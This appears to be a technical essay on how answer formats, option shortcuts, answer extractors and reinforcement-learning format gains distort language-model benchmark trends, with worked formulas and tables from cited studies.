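If the classifier recognised some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it recognised 19% of the answers on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is harder for models that read the questions, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote its extra wrong options, which may share a recognisable style. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, was supposed to have fewer such shortcuts.

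These figures show how much a model can learn to extract from the options, which is more than models normally extract. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can answer without the question may also still use the question when it has one. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tested this with 820 questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair had the same two options but different correct answers, so a model that ignored the question could do no better than chance. Twelve models from the Llama 2 generation ranked almost the same on these pairs as on the original benchmarks (Kendall's τ of about 0.9), so shortcuts explain little of those models' ranking.

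Models that answer correctly without seeing the question may even be using real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read what models wrote while answering from the options alone. Some picked a number because it looked "messy", while others recalled facts about the options or inferred the missing question. On ARC, when models tried to infer the question, they inferred it correctly in 83% of the cases where their answer was right and 9% of the cases where it was wrong.

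### Measuring agreement with Scott's π

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, because a program can check mathematical answers by fixed rules. They took the program's verdicts on free-text answers from Qwen2.5-7B as the truth and measured how well each method agreed with them, problem by problem. Their measure is Scott's π:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

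P_e = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

P_o is the share of answers on which two methods agree, and p and q are the shares that each method marks correct. P_e is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each marked answers correct at random with probability (p + q)/2. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a model can produce the right answer to 50 of 100 problems, but gets credit for 80 on multiple choice, made up of 48 of those 50 plus 32 that it can't answer unaided. The two methods agree on 66 problems, the 48 that both mark right and the 18 that both mark wrong. The average rate of right answers is 0.65, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. That makes π (0.66 − 0.545)/0.455, or about 0.25, which means that 66% agreement is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

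| Grading method on MATH | π |
|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the truth, the model got credit for a problem it couldn't solve in free text. But a low π doesn't always mean the average is wrong. Judging each option separately gave the model a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, although π was only 0.43. Forecasters work with averages, so they can tolerate more error on individual questions than π might suggest.

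Answers to MATH problems are short and easy to compare. For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, two of the researchers graded about 800 responses per benchmark by hand, using web searches and calculators. They analysed the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both considered specific enough to have one answer. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with the humans, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice agreed even less. The human graders also used the reference answers, so this comparison can't detect errors in the answer key.

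The format also changed how 17 models ranked. On MMLU-Pro, R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably in the ranking when they had to write their answers, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. GPQA-Diamond scores dropped by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 850 paired items about the day's news, with and without options, and the ranking stayed the same even though average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without the options.

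### Raised trends and tilted trends

A benchmark can overstate every model's ability and still give the right rate of progress. Let a be the share of questions a model can answer unaided, and s the share of the remaining questions that it gets right once it sees the options, whether by guessing, elimination or a shortcut. Then:

score with options = a + (1 − a) × s

Here are two invented models under different assumptions about the options:

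| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No options | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Options add 25 points to both scores | 65% | 85% | 20 points |
| Options rescue 40% of the remaining questions for both | 64% | 76% | 12 points |
| Options rescue 30% for the older model, 60% for the newer | 58% | 84% | 26 points |

If showing the options adds the same number of points to the older and newer models' scores, the trend line rises but its slope stays correct. If the options let both models correctly answer the same share of the questions they would otherwise miss, the line is too flat, because the newer model would miss fewer questions. Random guessing has this effect, and with four options it shrinks every gain by a quarter. The line is too steep only if newer models exploit the options so much better than older ones that this outweighs the flattening.

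In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without their options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. The larger model from each of six developers led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Guessing alone would shrink a 13.4-point gap by a quarter, to 10.05 points, so the narrower gap doesn't show that smaller models depend more on the options.

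Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use a formula that removes the effect of guessing. For questions with k options, it compares accuracy with options (A_MC) and accuracy in free text (A_FT):

exploitation = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

The formula gives about 19 points for both the smaller and the larger models when applied to the averages in the medical study, so showing the options raised both groups' scores equally, beyond what guessing would add. These models all date from 2024 to 2026, so the comparison is mainly of size rather than age.

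### Do newer models gain more from the options?

Reasoning models probably exploit answer options more than other models do. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and generally found this pattern. When the question was hidden, even the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. Developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, so a trend in multiple-choice scores that runs through that period could be too steep. However, the study graded free-text answers by fixed rules, so correct answers in an unexpected form counted as wrong, which made the options look more helpful than they were.

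Successive OpenAI models show a clear increase in what they can extract from options alone. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used questions from Ukraine's exam for appellate judges, whose options are complete legal statements. One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of the law. Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, then gave other models the options for the remaining 8,128. The last column subtracts what each model would score from its habit of preferring certain letters:

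| Model | Accuracy without the question | Points above letter habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 3.1 |

The correction matters because Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% just by answering A 92% of the time. The exam has been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no evidence that the newer models were recalling its questions. The same test found nothing above chance on a German-language law benchmark whose options only refer back to the question ("i and iii").

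These results show that a newer model could gain more from the options, but not that it does. GPT-5.6 correctly answered about 96% of a sample of these questions when it could read them, and it may have known most of those answers without the options. The results also show a problem with cleaning a benchmark by removing questions that one model can guess. Stronger models can still guess some of the remaining questions, so the cleaning could bias a later trend in scores.

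Other evidence points the opposite way. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* re-scored GPT-4 directly, testing it in two rounds on 191 practice questions for the UK's medical licensing exam:

| | First round | Second round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 88.0% | 93.7% | 5.8 points |
| Without options | 68.1% | 81.7% | 13.6 points |

Measured progress was less than half as fast with options as without them. Guessing among four options would shrink a 13.6-point gain only to 10.2 points, so part of the difference probably arose because scores with options were already close to 100%. This result comes from one model and a small set of questions, but the same ceiling affects every benchmark near saturation. In Raman and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% in free text, so its measured exploitation of the options could not exceed 17 points,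 even if it got every four-option question right.

Newer model versions don't always use more shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined written solutions to science benchmark questions and found that shortcuts became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but more common in the newest Claude Opus model.

Training on multiple-choice questions may matter more than a model's age. In the medical study, Google's medical MedGemma models had the two largest drops without options, 40.0 and 37.6 points. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that two medical models trained on multiple-choice data also did worse without options, but a third such model did not. If developers added more such data over time, the trend would tilt upward, partly because models learned the answer format.

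There is no good reason to assume that showing answer options made the whole trend too steep. That effect is most plausible where a series moves from ordinary models to reasoning models while scores are still well below the ceiling. Guessing and saturation tend to flatten the trend, and a forecaster can correct for guessing with the formula above.

### Choosing questions that still have one answer

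As with cloze scoring, some questions make no sense without their options. Many others become ambiguous, because the options indicate how specific the answer should be or rule out other reasonable answers.

Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how answerable each MMLU-Pro question was without its options. The rubric came from *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024), which had turned nine multiple-choice datasets into open questions. About 5,500 of 12,000 questions scored at least 8 out of 10. People then checked a sample of 800 of these and accepted 493, so fewer than a third of all MMLU-Pro questions would probably pass both checks. Raman and colleagues used simpler rules, dropping questions that contained phrases such as "which of the following" or didn't end in a period or question mark, which left 7,130 questions.

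Filtering out questions that can't be answered without their options changes the mix of subjects. Questions in law, psychology and history often drop out, while those with numerical answers tend to stay. A forecaster should therefore use the same filtered questions for every model and recalculate the multiple-choice scores on them, because a change in subjects could otherwise look like an effect of format.

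Testers can keep some of the discarded questions in other ways. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) pools the options of several questions, which makes guessing far less likely to succeed. On the reading benchmark QuALITY, the best model got every question right in 79% of groups when each question had its own options and in 68% when the options were pooled. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone but can't infer what it asked, so it doesn't flag questions that models solve through knowledge.

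### One matcher for every year

A single recent matcher should grade all the responses, old and new, with the same prompt and random variation switched off. If testers instead graded each generation of models with a matcher from that generation's year, improvements in the matchers would become part of the trend. As a matcher, Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, was roughly as unreliable as multiple choice. The chosen matcher should also have published weights, so that no company can change or withdraw it. Chandak and colleagues found no significant changes in ranking when they switched between DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B. Scout agreed best with people. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to discuss.

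Even a good matcher makes mistakes. If it rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, the measured score is:

measured score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × w

If the matcher rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, and both rates are the same for every model, each measured gain is the true gain times (1 − r − w). When both rates are 3%, the measured trend is only 6% too flat. Error rates that vary with a model's age distort the trend more. Suppose two models each know half the answers and w is 3% for both, but the matcher rejects 10% of the older model's correct answers, because they are buried in rambling text, and only 2% of the newer model's. The older model scores 46.5% and the newer one 50.5%, a 4-point difference caused entirely by the matcher.

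An audit should therefore estimate r and w separately for each generation. People can grade an equal number of replies from each, without knowing which model wrote them. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an independent expert check 50 of their grader's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. That is encouraging, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of about 10%. Suzgun and colleagues graded every answer with three different models, and all three agreed on 94.7% of them. This is a useful second check, although all three could make the same mistake.

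Errors in the answer key also lower free-text scores more than multiple-choice scores. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared multiple choice with answers that models computed themselves. Removing problems with suspect keys raised computed accuracy by 6 to 18 points but multiple-choice accuracy by only 2 to 6. A model can pick the key's wrong answer from a list, but it is unlikely to calculate that answer. Faulty keys lower strong models' scores the most, so they flatten the trend in free-text scores.

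### When older models can't follow the instructions

Hiding the options removes one format effect but can introduce another, because the model has to give its answer in a form that can be graded. Chandak and colleagues asked models to put their final answer between special tags and graded only what was inside. Recent assistants do this easily, but a base model from 2021 may ignore the tags, continue with another question, or never stop writing. Suppose an older and a newer model both know half the answers, but the newer one always gives a gradable reply and the older one does so only 70% of the time. The older model scores 35% and the newer one 50%, so learning to follow instructions looks like a 15-point gain in knowledge.

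Prompting a base model with a few solved examples that have short answers, such as "Answer: carbon dioxide", can reduce this penalty. The tester should cut off the model's text where it begins a new question. The matcher can then read everything before the cut, so missing tags don't matter. But the matching prompt allows a response to contain extra possible answers, and a model that lists several is more likely to include the right one. Limiting the response's length and counting only the first complete answer would help. Testers can also run newer models with both this prompt and their usual one to see how much the prompt alone changes the score.

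Testers should report unusable replies separately from wrong answers. In the invented example, the older model was right in 35 of its 70 usable replies, which gives its true accuracy of 50%. This estimate is reliable only if unusable replies are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones. Current chatbots still give unusable replies, but rarely. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 9.2% of errors on their main multiple-choice test to malformed replies, which made up about 1% of all answers.

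For models with published weights, a more thorough remedy is to give every model the same practice in writing answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, this brought the model ranking on the free-text benchmark NQ-Open much closer to the rankings on other benchmarks. Without equal practice, free-text scores can therefore mislead a forecaster as much as letter scores can.

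## Format and correct answers in gains from reinforcement learning

Many reasoning models get part of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks each final answer, and training makes solutions that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The program looks for the answer in a particular place, so a correct solution gets no reward if its answer is somewhere else. A model can therefore get more reward by solving more problems or by putting its answers where the program looks, and its benchmark scores can rise for either reason.

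### The same answer, scored twice

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning ends with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that often marks the final answer in math datasets. Both models are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes finds nothing in the base model's reply and marks it wrong.

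Lyu ran both models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions and scored the same replies with different extractors. According to a public extractor that reads only boxes, reinforcement learning had added 30.6 points. This is the reported gain. Lyu's own extractor, which also reads answers stated in ordinary text, found 9.8 points. This is the fixed-extractor gain. The format share follows from the two:

format share = (reported gain − fixed-extractor gain) / reported gain = (30.6 − 9.8) / 30.6 = 68%

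The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then on a line of its own, then after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, the reply counts as wrong. In this example it found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies but in only 7 of the trained model's, mostly because the base model had written out the whole option on a separate line. Another public extractor could read most of those replies, and the gain measured with it was only 1.0 point. That puts the format share at 97%, so 68% is probably too low.

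### Four pairs of 7B models

Lyu's main result pools four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, each with a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning in the SimpleRL project. Three pairs start from Qwen models and one from Mistral-7B, and all were tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The training had rewarded mathematics, so a gain on these benchmarks would normally suggest that the models had become better at reasoning in general.

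The average gain was 22.5 points with public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same replies. The pooled format share is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 87%. It covers 46 comparisons, each using one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu included a comparison only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's replies.

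The gap arises because the models write their answers in different places. Among the replies that the fixed extractor could read, 29.5% of those from base models and 66.9% of those from trained models contained a boxed answer. On the math benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, nearly all replies from both kinds of model contained one, and extractors that read only boxed answers showed almost no format gain.

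The result holds up under several changes:

| Change to the analysis | Format share |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Only prompts that ask for a boxed letter | 79% |
| Only prompts that don't ask for one | 86% |
| Every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain | 75% |
| Independent readers instead of the fixed extractor | 77% |

The independent readers were language models. Two read 2,720 replies without knowing the correct answer or which model wrote each reply, and a third settled disagreements. When the fixed extractor found a letter, the readers agreed with it 98.6% of the time. When it found none, they could often still identify an answer. They found a correct one in 52% of these replies from the trained models and 39% of those from the base models, which is why the readers' format share is slightly lower.

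In a pilot with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Lyu put the request for a boxed letter in the system message. The format share of the gain was 31%, compared with 86% and 88% for the same pair of models under the two main prompts. But the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies, against 24% for the trained model. When they did give one, the base model was right 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from giving readable answers more often. Lyu's formula doesn't count that as format, but a forecaster who wants to know what the models can answer correctly probably should.

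### The choice of extractor

The choice of extractor can even decide whether a model seems to have improved. These are the gains on the 500 ARC-Challenge questions from the example, all calculated from the same replies:

| Where the extractor looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the last box (two public extractors) | 30.6 |
| In a box, then for a letter in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's extractor) | 1.0 |
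| For a line such as "Answer: B" (OpenAI's simple-evals) | −1.8 |
| In all the places on Lyu's list | 9.8 |

Across the pairs, benchmarks and prompts that Lyu tested, the highest and lowest gains measured with public extractors differed by a median of 15 points. The format share was 85% and 83% with the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor.

The 82% is therefore not an estimate for developers' published gains. The SimpleRL team reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 18.6 points on MMLU, using a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's. The gain on Lyu's replies for the same pair, under the prompt that asks for a box, was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed one and −12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's. None of these is close to the published figure, because the prompts and sampling settings also differed.

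For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with a method called DAPO, the format share was 2%, with a confidence interval from −19% to 20%. When asked for a boxed answer, the 32B base model gave one in 99% of its replies, so training could do little to improve its use of that format. Lyu had declared before running this test that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, the 32B pair also came from a different laboratory and a different training recipe, so size may not be the reason for the low share.

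### Format gains in mathematics

The models in Lyu's study already boxed their answers to math problems. When a test asks for a less familiar format, reinforcement learning can produce a large format gain in mathematics too. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained small assistants on GSM8K and asked them to write the final answer after four hash signs. They scored the replies with a strict program that required the signs and a lenient one that otherwise took the last number in the reply. The rise in the lenient score estimates the gain in correct answers, and the rest of the strict gain is format:

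| Model and prompt | Strict score before → after | Gain from format | Gain in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original prompt | 11.1% → 75.4% | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% → 74.5% | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompt with one example | 55.5% → 72.3% | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original prompt | 77.7% → 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, original prompt | 65.6% → 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 |

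Rewording the prompt removed almost three quarters of the smallest model's format gain but changed its gain in correct answers by less than a point. The share of the model's total gain that came from format fell from 93% to 80%, even though the training was the same. For a forecaster, the gain in correct answers, measured in points, is therefore a steadier measure than the format share.

Learning one format can also make a model worse at another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used the hash signs in 95% of its replies when asked to. Chang and colleagues trained it five times with rewards for boxed answers. In four of the five runs, its use of the hash signs when asked fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the replies without them had a box instead. A test that accepted only hash signs would underestimate such a model's ability.

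The format share also depends on how long training lasts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a tool that splits a model's internal state into interpretable features. Training mainly strengthened features for arithmetic signs, line breaks and the marks around answers, and about 86% of that change happened in the first 50 steps. Adding the same features to the original model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached with a short round of reinforcement learning. Accuracy ignoring format changed much less.

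Du and colleagues then continued the training for 2,000 steps. Accuracy without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and strict accuracy also reached 40.8%. Because the two were now equal, any further gain would have to come from solving more problems. The format share can therefore be high in a short training run and much lower in a long run of the same training.

### Practice through reinforcement learning before the test

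Lyu compares models without changing them. Wang and Heckel instead give every model the same reinforcement learning before the test, as a version of train-before-test that needs no separate set of practice questions. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, writing 32 solutions at a time and earning a reward for correct ones. This teaches it what kind of reply the test expects.
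2. The model practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. It writes 32 solutions to each question, and those that reach the most common final answer earn the reward, whether or not that answer is correct.

Skipping the first stage, which uses a single example, can make the second stage fail. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies on a benchmark of hospital cases, and its accuracy was 25%. This happened because identical answers always agree with one another. The model adapted well when it started with the single example.

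Using a different single example changed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by less than a point, whereas fine-tuning on different datasets produced accuracies that varied by more than 16 points. The method is also faster than fine-tuning. For a small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models that other developers had trained from it. In published scores, these models led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had equal practice, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so this kind of distillation can apparently teach something that a short round of practice can't.

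A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. Its base version scored 0.6% on MATH500 and its tuned version scored 50.0%. After practice with one worked answer, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the tuned version's lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.8. One worked answer could hardly have taught the base version to solve these problems, so most of its initial failure must have had a cause other than inability to solve them.

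The scores before and after practice aren't fully comparable, because the "before" scores come from the original papers and Wang and Heckel measured the "after" scores themselves. They also limited replies to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that write long solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill may be one of these models, so its true lead could be larger.

### What majority voting teaches

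Rewarding the most common answer can make a model more reliable as well as teach it format, so the 27-point lead may not have come almost entirely from format. Suppose a model solves a problem in 14 of 32 attempts and its wrong answers are all different. The correct answer is the most common, so training rewards it until the model gets the problem right almost every time. Its score on that problem rises from 44% towards 100% with no change of format. This is a knowledge gain, because the model would also be right more often in another format.

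Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compared different rewards on the same model, which helps separate the two effects. A format-only reward pays the model for using the right format even if the answer is wrong. A confidence reward, their own proposal, pays it for being more certain of each token it writes. Neither uses the correct answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

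| Benchmark | Before training | Format-only reward | Majority-vote reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 17.2% | 27.0% |
| GPQA | 31.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 36.5% |

The majority-vote reward beat the format-only reward on all five benchmarks. On MATH500 it added 6.0 points, of which the format-only reward could account for 1.2. Training on the majority-vote reward therefore improves more than format, at least for an assistant that already follows instructions well.

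This makes Wang and Heckel's main result harder to interpret. The tuned models may have led because they knew the format, or because their training had already made them more reliable, and practice would have removed either advantage. The 27 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of format, like the gap that closed after fine-tuning. Either way, the lead was easy to reproduce, so it is weak evidence that the tuned models could reason in ways the base model couldn't.

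A model that practises on the test questions might also simply learn the answers. Wang and Heckel checked this by letting models practise on 250 of the 500 questions in MATH500 and testing them on the other 250. Accuracy was almost the same on both halves, so the gains don't depend on practising the same questions that are scored. The check doesn't show whether the models learned a format or became better at mathematics, because either would carry over to the other half.

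It also can't rule out contamination from before the practice, because a model that saw the whole benchmark in pretraining would do equally well on both halves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards leads Qwen2.5 models to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. The Llama result makes it less likely that memorised answers explain the whole pattern.

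### How good a control is a format-only reward?

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the format-only comparison on six assistants from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The confidence reward did better in 25 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the exceptions were on GSM8K, where some models already scored too high to gain much. They conclude that the confidence reward improves reasoning as well as format. However, on every benchmark except GSM8K, the models were tested on the same questions they trained on. AIME 2024 also has only 30 questions, so the large gain there is less certain than it looks.

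However, a format-only reward may not isolate the effect of format. When the same researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at random, it scored within half a point of its format-only results on every benchmark. The model's small gains from the format-only reward may therefore have little to do with format.

Random rewards had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers. Lyu cites a gain of 13.8 points for the same model when it was rewarded just for producing a box. Since random rewards raised the score more than the format reward did, training without correct answers must bring out something besides format. The effect of random rewards was small or negative in Llama and OLMo 2 models and largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems. Researchers still disagree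 about the cause, but forecasters shouldn't use Qwen2.5-Math's results on MATH-500 to estimate how much of benchmark progress in general came from learning formats.

### Latent improvement

Another method sets a limit on how much of a gain could come from format, without a second extractor or a second round of training. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, call a reply well formed if the extractor can find an answer in it. A reply scores only if it is both well formed and correct. They assume that well-formed replies are at least as likely to be correct as replies in general. The true share of correct replies is then at most the score divided by the share of well-formed replies, which gives a lower bound on the real improvement:

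latent improvement ≥ score after − (score before / share well formed before)

Suppose a model scores 40% before training and 80% of its replies are well formed. Then at most 40/80, or 50%, of its replies had the correct answer, regardless of format. If it scores 65% after training, format explains at most 10 of the 25 points gained.

Hübotter and colleagues applied this to models that had practised on 1,000 problems similar to those in each benchmark:

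| Model | Benchmark | Score before → after | Gain | Latent improvement (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 21.7% → 50.8% | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | 69.6% → 85.1% | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | CodeElo (programming) | 13.7% → 29.3% | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 52.5% → 60.0% | 7.5 | −26.3 |

Format can explain at most 61% of Qwen3-8B's gain on MATH500, at most 28% of its gain on AIME 2024, and almost none of its gain in programming. These limits are much lower than Lyu's 82%, partly because Qwen3-8B was already an assistant and partly because its training covered the same kind of problem as the tests.

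The negative figure implies that only about 61% of the smaller model's replies were well formed before training, not that the model got worse. Replies that ran past the limit of 8,192 tokens also counted as badly formed, and the formula allows for the possibility that they would have been correct as often as the finished ones. That probably greatly overstates their accuracy, since models tend to write more on harder problems. When many replies are badly formed, the bound is of little use to a forecaster.

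The measure can also be too high. If an extractor picks up numbers that weren't given as answers, too many replies count as well formed and the bound rises. Hübotter and colleagues therefore accepted only boxed answers in mathematics. They also reported each model's best result during training, which favors lucky results on a test as short as AIME. Their models did much worse on unrelated tasks than models trained for those tasks, so even a real gain of this kind is largely limited to the kind of task the model was trained on.

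### New solutions or more reliable ones

A gain that doesn't come from learning the answer format can still consist of solutions the model could already find some of the time. Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 at least once when given 64 attempts at each, so training had made it more likely to solve problems that were already within its reach.

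Hübotter and colleagues got a different result on harder problems. With 64 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 57% of the AIME 2025 problems before training and 79% after it. On GPQA, the share of problems solved with 64 attempts fell from 92% to 91%, although the score with one attempt rose by 9 points.

For forecasting benchmark scores, which usually count one attempt, making a model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve matters as much as teaching it to solve new ones. But if training only improves reliability, the score with one attempt can't rise above the share of problems the model could already solve in many attempts.

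### From small open models to frontier systems

Format likely accounts for a smaller share of the gains in frontier models, though none of these experiments re-scored one. Lyu's 82% comes from comparing base models with trained versions of themselves, while a trend in frontier scores mostly compares finished assistants, which have usually already learned to put an answer where the prompt asks for it. Frontier developers also train for far longer than the 50 steps in which Du and colleagues saw most of the format learning. The 32B result is consistent with a smaller format share, but it comes from only one pair of models.

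The high shares matter more to forecasters who use published results on small open models to estimate how much reinforcement learning adds per unit of compute. If most of the gain in those results comes from learning the answer format, the estimate will be too high, and applying it to larger models would carry the error into the forecast. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found that developers had extracted the answers from generated text for at least 13 of the 17 relevant sets of results. Those results could contain the same error, though the survey doesn't show how large it might be.

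Outsiders could measure this for commercial models, because re-scoring needs only the text of the replies, not token probabilities or weights. Generating all the replies for Lyu's main experiment took about 30 hours of chip time, and the scoring was done on a laptop. The method also works for models that a company has withdrawn, if someone kept their replies.

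## Predicting large models from small ones

Testers can re-score only existing models, but forecasters also want to know what a model will score before anyone trains it. They usually test small models and extend the trend. This fails when the small models all score at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Researchers call it emergence when a score stays near chance as models grow and then rises sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines emergent abilities as those absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extending the smaller models' results.

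### Why small models can show no trend

On a test with four options, a model that can't yet match options to letters scores about 25%, whatever it knows. A simple formula shows why:

letter score = b × k + (1 − b) × 25%

Here k is the score the model would get with perfect symbol binding, and b is the share of questions on which its binding works. While b is zero, k has no effect on the score. In this invented example, k rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

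| Training compute (FLOP) | k | b | Letter score | Cloze score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 35% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| 10²¹ | 45% | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| 10²² | 55% | 5% | 26.5% | 40% |
| 10²³ | 65% | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| 10²⁴ | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |

A forecaster who tests the three smallest models by letter would draw a nearly flat line and predict 28% at 10²⁴ FLOP. One who waits for the fourth model and extends the latest jump would predict 88%. The actual score is 75%, so the first forecast is 47 points too low and the second is 13 points too high. The cloze scores of the three smallest models correctly predict the largest model's cloze score of 50%. But that is 25 points below its letter score, so the forecaster still needs a way to convert cloze scores into letter scores.

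### Practice moves the take-off point

If small models score at chance because they have had too little training on the format, more of it should raise their scores to reflect what they know. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on the older models in their sample, which had probably been trained on the format least. They fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions, tested them on MMLU at several points during the fine-tuning, and each time estimated the compute at which scores rise above chance.

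Before practice, models needed about 10²² FLOP of training compute, the amount used for Pythia 6.9B, for their scores to be useful to a forecaster. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about a seventeenth as much, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the compute of Pythia 410M.

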